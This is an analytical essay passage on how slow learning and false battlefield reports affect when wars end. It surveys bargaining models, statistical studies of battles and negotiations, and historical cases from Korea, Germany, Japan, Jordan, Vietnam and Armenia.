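Yildiz (2004) argues in *Waiting to Persuade* that the prospect of learning can itself delay agreement. In his model, two sides bargain over a prize that loses value with each round of delay. Chance decides which side makes the offer in each round, and a side that makes more offers has more bargaining power. Both sides are optimistic about how often they will be chosen. Each expects the coming rounds to prove it right and persuade the other to accept worse terms, so both wait.

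Suppose one side expects to make half of all the offers and the other expects to make three quarters of them, so their expectations add up to 125%. Each round of delay shrinks the prize by 1%, and each side holds its belief about as firmly as if it had already watched four rounds. Yildiz's formulas imply that they will agree in the sixth round. Their expectations still add up to 111% after five rounds, and the excess would take 95 rounds to become too small to cause any delay. They settle once new evidence no longer changes the other side's mind by much, which happens long before they agree about their prospects.

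If each side held the same belief as firmly as if it had watched forty rounds, they would agree immediately, because there is little point in waiting to persuade someone who will hardly change their mind. In another article, Yildiz found that two sides will agree at once if both will stay optimistic for long enough. A later review, *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2011), adds that optimists will instead wait until the last moment if a deadline is near.

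By this reasoning, false information that slowed learning could lead to an earlier settlement, because each side would give up hope of convincing the other. The main objection is that neither side in Yildiz's model gets anything without an agreement, but an army can win outright. In the worked example, A refuses any share below 0.56 because it expects to do that well by fighting to the end, whatever B comes to believe. Yildiz's result fits a deadlocked war better, where neither side expects a military victory and each is waiting for the other to give up. When both sides expect to win on the battlefield, slower learning keeps their estimates apart and gives them no reason to settle sooner.

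Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, model wars that can end in military victory, and compare wars with and without learning from the fighting. A government makes offers to rebels who may be weak or strong. In one version, weak rebels are more likely to lose in any month, so each month the rebels survive is evidence that they are strong. In the other, both kinds are equally likely to survive, so the government can learn only from the offers the rebels refuse.

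If the government starts out confident that the rebels are weak and can make offers in quick succession, the longest possible war is at least twice as long when the government learns nothing from the fighting. But war is less likely to start without this learning, because weak rebels are more likely to accept one of the first offers. In one numerical example without learning, war breaks out 26% of the time and lasts at most 5.2 years. In a comparable example with learning, it breaks out 77% of the time and lasts at most 2.9 years. The examples also differ in how well strong rebels fight, so learning does not account for the whole difference.

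The average war lasts 1.0 years without learning and 1.2 years with it, but the two cases differ far more in how wars end. Military victory ends 97% of wars without learning, while 73% of wars with learning end in a deal. These figures assume that the government keeps any deal the rebels accept. If it can go back on a deal, as in Fearon's 2007 manuscript, and survival reveals nothing, there is no upper limit on how long the war can last.

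Accurate news can also raise the risk of war, as Fey showed with the skirmish. Suppose a country in the same model receives five accurate but noisy signals about its chances, and war would cost the two sides together less than about 0.12 of the prize. There is at least a one-in-six chance that the signals will leave the risk of war higher than if the country had received none, so losing them would sometimes help to avoid a war. The danger fades once a country has received enough signals, so the case for better information is stronger late in a long war than at the start of one.

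### Uncertainty about aims and intentions

The calculations so far concern military strength, but a government may also be unsure what its enemy wants. In the model in William Spaniel and Peter Bils's *Slow to Learn*, beliefs about the enemy's aims fail to converge because of how delay affects each kind of enemy. One that wants to conquer a whole country loses no more by waiting than one that wants a single province or less, so holding out does not reveal which it wants. Wars last longer as a result, and neither side benefits. If leaders instead make a single final offer, uncertainty about aims has the same effect as uncertainty about who would win. False claims about an enemy's aims may therefore be harder to correct than false claims about its army, because the fighting gives a government less to check them against.

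States can also misread what an enemy has done. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) studies two states that would each prefer peace if they could be sure the other was peaceful. Each fears that the other may be a "bad type" that always acts aggressively, and a peaceful act sometimes looks aggressive. If 5% of states are bad and 5% of peaceful acts look aggressive, nearly 10% of all acts will look aggressive, and only about half of those will come from a bad state. A peaceful state that sees one may still decide that it is safer to respond in kind.

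When two states deal with each other repeatedly, one may misread the other's action as hostile and respond with hostility. The other may not know it was misread, and so takes the response for unprovoked aggression. One mistake can then lead to a long period of conflict, which may become permanent or may end and later recur. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had concluded from a model of a single encounter that peaceful states would seldom fight each other by mistake, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that in repeated encounters such conflicts can remain likely even as the chance of a misreading shrinks towards zero. They do not model how a war ends, but a ceasefire faces a similar problem, since each side has to judge from uncertain reports whether the other is keeping to it. A few convincing fakes might break a ceasefire, even between sides that agree on who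 is stronger.

### Which reports leaders learn from

False reports slow the convergence of estimates only if decision-makers learn from them. Suppose the public sees a stream of battle reports, half of them random, while the commanders on both sides know the result of every battle. The commanders learn nothing from the reports, so they continue to use a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a deal becomes possible after the same seven or eleven battles as before. The public's mistaken beliefs can still prolong the war through a different mechanism, by making it more politically damaging for a leader to settle.

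Commanders usually know which towns they hold and how many of their own soldiers have died. They know less about the enemy's losses, its reserves and how long it is willing to fight, so false reports can affect those estimates more. Suppose they see the results of half their battles directly and depend on the half-random reports for the rest. Learning then takes about 1.6 times as long. If the reports on the other half were worthless, it would take only twice as long. Even a limited amount of reliable evidence therefore greatly reduces the delay, provided that leaders can tell it apart from the rest and are willing to believe it.

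False reports could also make it harder for leaders to learn from the other side's offers and refusals, even those delivered in private rather than through the news. If B knows that false reports have led the public in A to expect a great victory, it cannot tell whether A's leader refused an offer because his army is strong or because he is afraid to tell the public that it isn't.

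## Have past wars ended because beliefs converged?

If wars end once the two sides' estimates are close enough, peace should generally become more likely as fighting continues and both sides learn from it. Political scientists have tested this against records of battles, deaths and negotiations. These records do not include what leaders believed, so researchers have to infer learning from when wars ended. Their results fit the theory better for short wars than for long ones.

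### Battles and the timing of peace

*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay, 2008) was the first such test to use data on individual battles. Ramsay used a US Army dataset of 379 battles, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to Israel's war in Lebanon in 1982. He split wars between several countries into pairs of opponents, for a total of 35 pairs, and recorded whether each battle was the last between its pair. To measure how much the two sides had learned, he counted the days their armies had spent in battle.

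Ramsay compared two explanations of why states fight. In the first, they disagree about who would win, so each day of battle should bring their estimates closer and the chance of peace should rise steadily. In the second, some states may go to war because they bluffed about their resolve and the other side did not back down. The bluffers will want to get out quickly, which leaves only the wars in which both sides are determined, so the chance of peace should rise early and fall later.

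He found that the chance a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then declined for a long stretch. After 250 to 300 days it was lower than at the first battle. It climbed steeply again only in the very longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted. Surprising victories and defeats mattered less than historians often assume. The most extreme surprises raised the probability of peace from about 8% to 25%, but in his main model this increase could have been due to chance.

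Almost half of the battles in the dataset are from the Second World War, most of the wars involved Western powers or Israel, and naval battles are missing. Ramsay left out Vietnam because the dataset lists only one battle for it. The pattern held when he removed the Second World War or the Arab-Israeli wars, but it became statistically weaker when he allowed for fixed differences between wars and between decades.

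A falling chance of peace is also consistent with the two sides learning about strength. In the earlier worked example, where A and B learn only from battles, a strong A has a 36% chance of reaching a deal within two battles. If there is no deal, its chance over the next two is 27%, and the figure falls towards 22% as the war goes on. By then, the wars with one-sided early battles have ended, and the remaining ones have had mixed results. If A is weak, the chance starts at 16% and ends up at the same 22%.

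Alex Weisiger's *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) is more favourable to the theory. It uses new estimates of when each country's soldiers died in every war between states in the Correlates of War dataset, a standard list of wars. Settlement became more likely as total fighting grew, and countries were more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting had no such effect. Weisiger and Ramsay studied different sets of wars and measured fighting differently, which may explain why only Ramsay found a long decline.

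Weisiger also found that some of this learning happens when leaders change. New leaders with no political ties to whoever was in power when the war began were more likely to take office when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it. This was especially true in autocracies. In March 1849, after a long run of defeats by Austria, King Charles Albert of Sardinia went into exile. His son Victor Emmanuel took over on 23 March, opened talks three days later and had an armistice by the end of the month. Victor Emmanuel did have ties to his predecessor, but he could act on news that his father had resisted.

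### When talks end wars

Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025) uses more than 350 sources to record, for every day of 92 wars between 1823 and 2003, whether the two sides were negotiating. According to the chapter *Quantifying Two Centuries of War*, they were negotiating on 17% of the days. Only about a quarter of the 189 periods of talks ended the war.

Min expected leaders to avoid talks, because an offer to negotiate can look like weakness. Before 1945 they usually waited until one side was clearly winning. After 1945 the United Nations and other outsiders pressed them to talk much sooner. The table gives the results from *Fighting to Talk*, the chapter where Min tests this. The last two rows show how the chance of each event changed when the previous sixty days of fighting were one point more one-sided on his scale.

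| | Wars up to 1945 | Wars after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Days of war on which the sides negotiated | 11% | 28% |
| Periods of talks that outsiders prompted | 23% | 67% |
| Chance that talks would begin | 15% higher | No clear change |
| Chance that talks would end the war | 27% higher | 122% higher |

Min's findings support the theory, since a clear trend on the battlefield made talks more likely to succeed in both periods. The 122% estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 18% to over 300%. But when fighting is one-sided, the losing side also loses soldiers and territory, which would push it to settle even if it had learned nothing new. Ramsay tried to measure this pressure by comparing the two sides' casualty rates and found only a weak effect.

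Min's results count against I. William Zartman's well-known theory that wars become ready for settlement when both sides are stuck in a painful stalemate. Ramsay's results give it some support. In his data, a war was most likely to end when the two countries' overall resources were about equal, perhaps because neither then had much hope of winning.

Talks that the belligerents sought themselves ended the war 34% of the time, compared with 14% for talks that outsiders prompted. This could be because outsiders step in when a war is already hopeless. Min tested this explanation using 151 attempts at mediation and similar diplomacy after 1945. Half of the attempts came in the first third of the war, before the armies had had much chance to learn about each other, and outsiders were no more likely to intervene when the stakes were higher.

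Some governments also negotiate without wanting a settlement. *Time to Stop Talking*, the book's conclusion, cites Margaret Thatcher, who refused talks during the Falklands War because she thought Argentina would drag them out until Britain could no longer use force. Ukraine rejected a Russian call for talks in October 2022 because it feared that Russia wanted time to conscript and resupply, and Russian sources later confirmed that this was the plan. Failed talks are therefore poor evidence that the two sides still disagree about who is stronger, since one side may have agreed to talk to gain time to shift the balance of strength.

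Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, extended Min's data and estimated that wars after 1914 were 29% less likely to end after negotiations than earlier wars. He also found that many wars are too unequal for misjudged strength to explain them. In about a quarter, one side had at least ten times the other's military capacity. In his model, each side knows how strong the other is, but not whether the other would ever give in. The weaker side fights to persuade its opponent that it never will. His measure may exaggerate the mismatch, since a great power rarely commits everything it has to a small war. But if he is right, much of what the sides learn in unequal wars is about each other's determination, which battle results reveal less directly than strength.

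### Fighting on when the balance is clear

Weisiger's earlier book, *Logics of War*, gives the strongest evidence that slow learning is not the main cause of the worst wars. It compares three explanations for long and costly wars, using statistics on two centuries of wars and nine case studies. Leaders who expected an easy victory usually learned quickly, and with fairly few casualties, that they were wrong, which made a negotiated agreement possible. The few extremely destructive wars came mainly from mistrust of the enemy's intentions.

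One of his cases is the Paraguayan War of 1864–70. Paraguay depended on a river route to the Atlantic that ran through Argentina and Uruguay. When Brazil and Argentina intervened in Uruguay, Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, feared that they would cut his country off, and he attacked both. The attack failed, and Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay invaded Paraguay. *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, another of Min's chapters, recounts that the two sides never negotiated because neither expected the other to keep a settlement. The war ended only when Solano López died in battle, and by then about 70% of Paraguay's population was dead. Better information about who was winning would have changed little.

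Dan Reiter makes a similar argument in *How Wars End* (2009), citing Britain's refusal to settle in 1940 as one example. Min accepts that commitment problems explain some diplomatic silence but points out that the United States negotiated for years in Korea and Vietnam, where he thinks such problems also existed.

Past conflict can have a similar effect through domestic politics. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Long studies wars between 1846 and 1985 and argues that a history of fighting makes the people whose support a leader needs more eager for military victory. The leader can then accept fewer settlements without losing power.

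### Korea, 1950–53

In Korea, the two sides broadly agreed about the military balance two years before the war ended. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and expected to win within a month. By September it had driven the defenders back to Busan in the far south-east. An American-led United Nations force then landed at Incheon, behind the North Korean army, and advanced almost to the Chinese border. China sent in more than 300,000 troops in November and pushed the UN force back beyond Seoul. By June 1951 the front had settled near the original border at the 38th parallel.

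The first year of fighting therefore showed that hopes of quick victory on both sides of the border and in Beijing were mistaken. By then the United States had suffered about 74,000 casualties, South Korea about 180,000, and North Korea and China more than 1.1 million. According to Min's chapter *The “Talking War” in Korea*, leaders on both sides had privately concluded that neither could win outright. Tuck likewise says in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars* that the chance of a clear victory had gone within twelve months.

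The Korean armistice talks began on 10 July 1951 and took two years and more than 700 meetings. By late November the negotiators had agreed to draw the armistice line along the front instead of at the 38th parallel. The UN side offered to keep that line if the parties reached a full agreement within thirty days, and the Communist side used the month to reinforce its positions. In February 1952 the Communist side proposed the Soviet Union as a neutral supervisor of the armistice, although Soviet pilots were secretly fighting in the war. Min thinks the proposal was meant to stall the talks.

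The hardest question was what to do with prisoners, because many of those in UN camps did not want to go back. Some were Chinese Nationalists whom the Communists had forced into their army, and others were South Koreans whom the North had conscripted. The Communist side demanded that everyone go home, as the 1949 Geneva Convention required, but President Harry Truman refused to send prisoners back against their will. In BackStory's *Segment from Mission Accomplished*, Gideon Rose, a former editor of *Foreign Affairs*, traces Truman's refusal to the end of the Second World War, when the Allies returned Soviet prisoners to Stalin, who imprisoned or killed many of them.

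The two sides could have divided the prisoners between them, as they could money or land, but both governments treated the issue as a matter of principle. Canada suggested a ceasefire first and a decision about the prisoners later. According to an army history reposted by Korean War Online, staff in the US Army and State Department objected because a ceasefire would remove the military pressure on their opponents. The UN side suspended the talks in October 1952.

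Dwight Eisenhower, who as a candidate had spoken of using atomic weapons, became president in January 1953, and Joseph Stalin died in March. Stalin had urged China and North Korea to bargain hard because he thought a longer war would wear down American resolve, strain US alliances and let the Soviets spy on US forces. His successors cared more about securing their own power and told both countries to seek a way out.

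Talks resumed in April, and the Communist side accepted voluntary return on 4 June. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed any peace that left Korea divided, and on 18 June he released about 25,000 anti-Communist prisoners to wreck the deal. The Communists replied with a final offensive and then signed the armistice on 27 July. The following January, according to *The Hijacked War*, 14,220 Chinese prisoners left for Taiwan.

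Elizabeth Stanley's *Paths to Peace* (2009) uses Korea to argue that a change in a warring state's governing coalition is often needed to end a war. Stalin's death is good evidence for this because it had nothing to do with the fighting. The front had hardly moved, but the communist side gave up its main demand within three months of his death. Eisenhower had taken office only weeks before Stalin died, though, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the death.

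In the bargaining formula, both sides have a reason to settle because continued fighting hurts them. In the Korean War, Stalin had great influence over the Communist side, but the fighting did him little harm because Chinese and North Korean soldiers bore most of it. He saw advantages in a longer war whichever side was winning, so he would have had little reason to stop even if everyone had agreed about the situation at the front.

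A defender of the convergence theory could reply that the two sides still disagreed about resolve. Stalin expected the Americans to tire, and the American general James Van Fleet wrote in September 1951 that the Communists would want peace before winter. Both were wrong about how soon the other side would give in, so the two sides still had something to learn after the front had settled. But the same could be said of any long war, because a government that keeps refusing terms always leaves some doubt about how long it will hold out.

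Min tested the idea of gradual convergence on several thousand pages of negotiation transcripts. He used text analysis and machine learning to estimate how seriously each delegation was negotiating, and compared the results with daily military reports. The two sides did not move steadily towards agreement. They discussed terms more seriously when recent fighting had favoured one side, and turned to accusations and propaganda when it had been indecisive. Battles influenced the bargaining but did not settle it for two years, during which China suffered half of its casualties.

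### Germany, 1914–18

Germany in the First World War is the main case in Goemans's *War and Punishment*. The government's aims were high from the start. On 9 September 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg approved a programme that included taking a French iron ore field, making Belgium a dependent state and dominating the economy of central Europe. German armies were then close to Paris, but they began to retreat that week. On 18 November the army's chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Bethmann Hollweg that Germany could not defeat Russia, France and Britain together and should seek a separate peace with Russia.

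Germany's aims did not shrink after that, as they should have if aims followed expectations. In April 1917, weeks after the United States joined the war, German leaders met at Kreuznach and agreed on aims at least as large as those of 1914, including annexations on the Baltic coast and lasting control over Belgium. In July the German parliament voted by 212 to 126 for a peace without forced annexations. The army's leaders, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, ignored the vote.

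Goemans explains this as gambling for resurrection, because the rulers expected even a modest loss to lead to revolution or exile. A return to the 1914 borders would also have given the population nothing in return for its dead, so the rulers needed larger gains as the losses grew. Ramsay cites Goemans's book as a leading explanation of why a leader may prefer war even without uncertainty about the enemy.

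This account probably understates how much German expectations changed. The revolutions of 1917 took Russia out of the war, and the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918 gave Germany huge gains in the east. Ludendorff could move troops west and attack before most of the American army arrived. His spring offensive was a gamble, but he had better grounds for hope than Falkenhayn had in 1914. Distrust also mattered, because the generals wanted Belgian territory partly in expectation of another war with France and Britain, and a promise of future peace would not have been a substitute for that territory.

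The German public learned how badly the First World War was going only at the end. Censors controlled military news, and victory over Russia made success seem close. After heavy defeats from August 1918, Hindenburg and Ludendorff told the Kaiser on 29 September that Germany needed an armistice at once. An army officer told the leaders of the parliamentary parties on 2 October, and many were stunned. Ludendorff wanted these parties to join the government and take responsibility for the peace. Revolution broke out within weeks, the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands on 10 November, and the armistice followed the next day.

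In Goemans's account, the Kaiser kept fighting because he feared the sort of punishment he later suffered, exile. Public ignorance made it easier to continue the war, since people who expect to win have less reason to demand peace, but the public did not make the decisions. Telling the public the truth in 1916 might have shortened the war by strengthening the parties that wanted a compromise, or it might have brought on the revolution that the rulers feared.

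### How much slower learning could add

A war can go on for a long time even when the two sides agree about who is stronger, as the Korean War did after 1951. A war can also end quickly without a negotiated agreement. Uganda and Tanzania went to war in October 1978, and the Organisation of African Unity arranged two rounds of talks, both of which failed. Tanzanian troops took the Ugandan capital in April 1979 and removed Idi Amin. By Min's count, a third of wars between states ended without a negotiated agreement.

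The two long wars allow a rough estimate of how much longer a war could last if the sides learned more slowly. In Korea, the sides needed about twelve of the war's 37 months to conclude that neither could win. If false information had doubled that time and left the rest of the war unchanged, the war would have lasted about a third longer. Falkenhayn reached his conclusion three and a half months into a war of 51 months, so doubling that time would have added only about 7%. The true figure for Germany would be higher, because its leaders' hopes rose again in 1917.

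Slower learning would have a larger proportional effect on the short wars that Weisiger describes, in which misjudged strength is the main problem. If leaders need four months of fighting to see their mistake and then settle, doubling that time would double the length of the war. The extra four months would still be less than the two years that the Korean War continued after reaching a stalemate.

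These estimates include only the time leaders need to judge military strength. Any effect of false reports on trust between the enemies or on politics at home would be additional, and could prolong a war after the military balance has become clear.

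## False information in wars before generative AI

The estimates for Korea and Germany assume that false information can slow leaders' learning. Armies and governments issued false reports long before generative AI, so we can check that assumption against past wars. In four cases between 1944 and 2020, historians can say fairly well who believed such reports and for how long. It is much harder to tell whether the reports delayed peace or changed its terms.

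### Japan after the air battle off Formosa

In October 1944 American aircraft carriers raided Okinawa and Formosa (now Taiwan) before the invasion of the Philippines, and Japanese aircraft attacked the carriers from 12 to 16 October. Japan's Imperial General Headquarters announced that its airmen had sunk or damaged 45 ships, including 11 carriers sunk. According to *台湾沖航空戦並ニ関連電報綴*, a note by Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, on telegrams from the battle, the real result was two badly damaged cruisers. Yamada (2006), in *昭和天皇と軍事情報*, a study of the military information that reached Emperor Hirohito, counts six damaged American ships and none sunk.

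Vice Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, who commanded the air fleet that made the attacks, explained the error in a 1952 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Japan had few experienced airmen left. Half of his night-attack force came from the army, where almost nobody could tell one type of warship from another. In the dark, crews mistook destroyers for cruisers and the flashes of enemy guns for hits. When several planes attacked the same ship, each crew might report a separate success, and headquarters added up the claims.

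Senior officers knew that front-line units exaggerate, and they tried to check their claims. On 14 October the commander of the night-attack force reported that his men had sunk between 9 and 13 carriers in two nights. According to Yamada, Imperial General Headquarters waited for the Combined Fleet, the navy's main operational command, to review this claim. Seven hours later the Combined Fleet returned the same figures. It also changed some reports of damaged ships into reports of sunk ones. Headquarters then reduced the total and told the Emperor that the airmen had sunk ten carriers and damaged six. Its intelligence officers had counted 16 carriers in the American force, so even the reduced total implied that every one had been sunk or damaged.

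Headquarters treated the Combined Fleet's message as independent confirmation, but it was a copy of the original report. A copy reads the same whether the original is true or false, so the message should not have made headquarters more confident in the report.

Fukudome had studied earlier claims and thought the true result was about a third of the reported one. In WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 44, Commander Moriyoshi Yamaguchi*, another officer tells American interrogators that he also cut the published figure to a third, which still left about ten ships, five of them carriers. The true result was less than a tenth of the claim. Cutting claims by a fixed proportion works only if the exaggeration stays the same, but here it had more than tripled because the crews were less skilled than Fukudome believed.

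On the first morning of the battle, Fukudome had watched a dogfight from his command post and clapped as planes fell in flames, until he saw that they were all Japanese. He corrected that mistake within moments because the fight was overhead, but the American fleet was hundreds of miles from most of the officers who had to judge its condition. On 16 October search planes found 13 American carriers still in the area, and Fukudome later wrote that their reports convinced him the enemy had suffered little. He may have remembered his judgment too favorably, since his own air fleet had insisted that the claims were accurate. Other commanders took the carriers for the remains of a beaten force covering its retreat, and the navy still published its total of 45 ships on 19 October.

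American troops landed on the Philippine island of Leyte the next day. Japan's army had planned to make its main stand on Luzon, further north, and only delay the Americans elsewhere. According to *The Japanese Reaction*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, one Japanese command had already argued for fighting the decisive battle wherever the Americans landed, because they could use any captured island as an air base. After the supposed victory off Formosa, all the commands agreed. The army sent large reinforcements to Leyte and lost most of them. The false report helped settle an existing argument, so the army might have changed its plan anyway.

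Inoue (2010), in *陸軍による海戦情報入手とその後の意志決定*, studied what the Japanese army knew about two sea battles and found that staff officers' diaries do not support army veterans' later claim that the navy hid the truth from them. Japan lost four carriers in the Battle of Leyte Gulf on 25 October. Two days later the navy told the army staff about these and nearly all its other losses, and estimated that the Americans still had about six fast carriers almost undamaged and ten or more smaller ones. Even this estimate, which was too low, did not describe a beaten fleet. The army staff nevertheless decided that the battle had gone well and that Japan needed one more push. That night the head of its operations section told commanders in the Philippines that the American carrier force had suffered a nearly fatal blow.

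The army had also hidden the extent of Japan's losses at the Battle of Midway in 1942 from its own officers. Its leaders in Tokyo learned within a day or two that Japan had lost four carriers. A former army minister, then commanding Japan's forces in China, heard a month later that Japan had lost two.

Japan's leaders hoped to win one large battle and then negotiate from a stronger position, and Hirohito recalled after the war that he had supported fighting on Leyte for this reason. A falsely reported victory made the plan look more promising and may have delayed serious thought of peace. But Japan fought on until August 1945, long after events had disproved the claims. The troops, ships and planes it lost at Leyte may even have hastened its defeat.

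### Egypt's victory reports to Jordan

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Egypt's commander, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, told Jordan that his forces had disabled three quarters of the attacking planes, and ordered the Egyptian general in charge of the Jordanian front to attack. Radar then showed a large group of aircraft flying from Egypt towards Israel. They were Israeli planes going home, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser told King Hussein of Jordan that they were Egyptian planes going to bomb Israel. Jordan began shelling Israel before noon.

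Hussein had reasons to believe Egypt. Jordan had information that Israel would strike Egyptian airfields on 5 or 6 June, and when Hussein passed on the warning, the Egyptian high command replied that it was prepared. He therefore expected to hear of a successful Egyptian defence. Radar showed planes flying from Egypt towards Israel, which seemed to confirm this, but planes would have flown in that direction whichever side was winning.

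The mistake lasted about a day. By 6 June Hussein was asking the American, British, French and Soviet ambassadors to arrange a ceasefire. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*, Washington told its diplomats to urge Israel to accept, and suggested that the ceasefire might have to stay secret for a time so that the king could keep control at home. An earlier ceasefire was therefore possible in principle once Hussein knew the truth, but by then he had little to bargain with.

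Egypt's false reports could hardly have prolonged the 1967 war, which lasted six days. They may have changed the outcome for Jordan, which lost East Jerusalem and the West Bank by 7 June. Israel had told Jordan through the United Nations that it would not attack if Jordan stayed out. King Hussein might have fought anyway, because he had signed a defence pact with Egypt the week before the war and feared a revolt by his many Palestinian subjects if he did nothing.

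Egyptian radio told the public the same story. Soldiers retreating across the Sinai heard that their army was close to a historic victory. Middle East Forum's *The Lie That Won't Die*, an article from an American think tank sympathetic to Israel, describes how Egypt combined these reports with the claim that American and British forces had joined the attack. Time's *Middle East*, from 1967, prints a telephone call in which Nasser proposed that Egypt, Jordan and Syria should all announce that American and British planes had taken part. Hussein later admitted that the planes over Jordan had all been Israeli. Nasser did not withdraw the claim until 1968, and an Egyptian school textbook published in 1999 still repeated it.

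The Israeli advance disproved the false reports of victory within days. The story about American planes has lasted for decades because no later event could disprove it to people who wanted to believe it. It may also have made defeat easier for Nasser to admit, since losing to a superpower is less humiliating than losing to a small neighbour, and a lie that protects a leader from blame can make it easier for him to stop fighting.

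### Body counts in Vietnam

The United States measured its progress in Vietnam partly by counting enemy dead, because the war had no continuous front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, aimed to kill communist soldiers faster than North Vietnam and its southern allies could replace them. Even a moderate exaggeration of the count could make a stalemate look like progress toward victory. If the communists could replace 10,000 soldiers a month, and American and South Vietnamese forces killed 8,000 but reported 11,000, an enemy force that was growing by 2,000 a month would appear to be shrinking by 1,000.

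Historians disagree about how far the body count misled the high command. According to *The Tet Offensive*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press collection, it was Westmoreland's main measure, and his headquarters kept sending Washington reports of progress based on rising counts. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, disputes this, drawing on the work of Gregory Daddis, a historian and army officer whose dissertation, Daddis (2009), *No Sure Victory*, is about how the US Army measured its effectiveness in the war. According to the article, Westmoreland knew the weaknesses of the body count, and his command collected more than 180 measures of the war. The worst exaggeration occurred in field units, where commanders relied on the count to judge success, which gave their subordinates a reason to inflate it.

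The total count of communist dead in Vietnam may have been roughly right, because units exaggerated but also missed many soldiers who died out of their reach. American estimates of the enemy's strength were less accurate, and usually well below the true figure. In 1967 the CIA and Westmoreland's staff argued over whether to count part-time militia. The military left them out, which kept its total below 300,000. Even an accurate count of the dead would have been little help in judging how many more deaths North Vietnam's leaders were willing to accept.

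In November 1967 Westmoreland told journalists in Washington that the end of the war was coming into view. On 30 and 31 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities and bases throughout South Vietnam. The usual view is that the Americans won militarily but lost politically. In History News Network's *What You Know About the Tet Offensive May Not Be Quite Right*, the historian Edwin Moïse accepts this but argues that people often exaggerate both the victory and the defeat. The communist leaders were also mistaken, as they had hoped for a general uprising in the cities that never came.

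Both sides had thus learned that they had been too optimistic. President Lyndon Johnson limited the bombing of North Vietnam on 31 March and offered talks, which opened in May. On this timetable, false optimism could have delayed negotiations by a year or so. But in 1967, well before Tet, Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had privately told him that more troops and bombing would not win the war.

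The talks then took until January 1973 to produce an agreement. About two thirds of the Americans who died in the war died after 1967. As in Korea, both sides fought on for years after they had good reason to doubt that they could win outright, and false battlefield reports can explain at most the fighting before that point.

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh lies inside Azerbaijan, but its mainly Armenian population had governed itself since a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. Armenian officials repeatedly told the public that their side was holding, and martial-law rules restricted criticism of the war effort. On 8 November Azerbaijan's president announced that his army had taken Shusha, a town on the heights above the regional capital. Armenian officials denied it, but the next day a spokesman for Karabakh's president admitted the loss of the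 town.

In the early hours of 10 November 2020, Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, announced on Facebook that he had agreed to a ceasefire. According to Global Voices' *Armenia plunges into crisis after deal ends fighting in Karabakh* (2020), he said he had relied on "a deep analysis of the military situation". Protesters stormed the parliament and took over its podium. Felgenhauer (2020) reports in *The Karabakh War Ends as Russian Troops Move In* that Armenia had to hand over the districts of Kalbajar by 15 November and Lachin by 1 December. Much of the public learned how badly the war was going only when it ended, as in Germany in 1918.

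Pashinyan knew more than the crowd did. Armenia's chief of the general staff, Onik Gasparyan, said afterwards that in the first days of the war he had advised the leadership to end it quickly. Official optimism probably misled the public more than it misled the government, so if it prolonged the war, it did so by making a settlement harder to explain.

There is some evidence that better terms were available earlier. Vladimir Putin said after the war that he had persuaded Azerbaijan to stop fighting on about 20 October, when Armenians still held Shusha, if the Azerbaijanis who had fled the town could return. Pashinyan refused, and the war continued for about three more weeks, during which Armenia lost Shusha. He later said that the returning residents would have outnumbered the Armenians there and could have controlled the road to the regional capital. His stated objection was a commitment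 problem, since he feared what Azerbaijan would do with the town later. The public's expectation of victory would also have made the offer hard to accept, and both reasons may have influenced him.

He also survived the defeat politically and won an election in June 2021. If he kept fighting because he feared the public, he probably overestimated the danger.

Overconfidence in Armenia began before the 2020 war. AIR Center's *How Armenian myths helped Azerbaijan's victory* (2021) describes a common Armenian belief that the country's tanks would reach Baku if fighting resumed. The AIR Center, a think tank in Baku, has an interest in saying so. But *Comparing the two Karabakh Wars between Armenia and Azerbaijan*, a journal article on causes of the defeat other than technology, also includes military forecasts among the differences between Armenia's success in 1994 and its failure in 2020.

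False reports from Azerbaijan added to the confusion. In JAMnews' *Misinformation in the Karabakh conflict*, a writer in Armenia who analysed Azerbaijani media says there was so much fake news that people struggled to tell it from real military reports. This probably made Armenians slower to believe true Azerbaijani announcements, such as the one about Shusha.

### Whose false reports people believed

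The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Who believed the false reports | Where most of them came from | How long the belief lasted | Possible effect on peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1944 | Headquarters, the Emperor and the public | Japan's own airmen and commanders | Days near the battle, weeks elsewhere | Moved the main battle to Leyte, with no clear effect on when the war ended |
| Jordan, 1967 | King Hussein and his commanders | Egypt, Jordan's ally | About a day | May have cost Jordan the West Bank |
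| United States in Vietnam | Some leaders and much of the public | American field units and headquarters | A year or more, until Tet | May have delayed talks by about a year |
| Armenia, 2020 | Mainly the public | Armenian officials | About six weeks | May have helped to delay a ceasefire by three weeks |

In all four cases, the most damaging reports came from a side's own officials or from an ally. Governments expect the enemy to lie and discount what it says, but they need their own officers' reports to run the war. Those officers report to people who can reward or punish them, which can distort their reports. The Russian army in Ukraine has the same problem. The falsehoods reached leaders as numbers, telegrams and telephone calls from people whose job was to know the facts, and none depended on convincing pictures.

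These cases may exaggerate the pattern, because they are famous examples of self-deception and deception by allies. Enemies sometimes deceive each other too. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and fake radio traffic to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the landings. The deception worked partly because German intelligence believed the double agents were its own.

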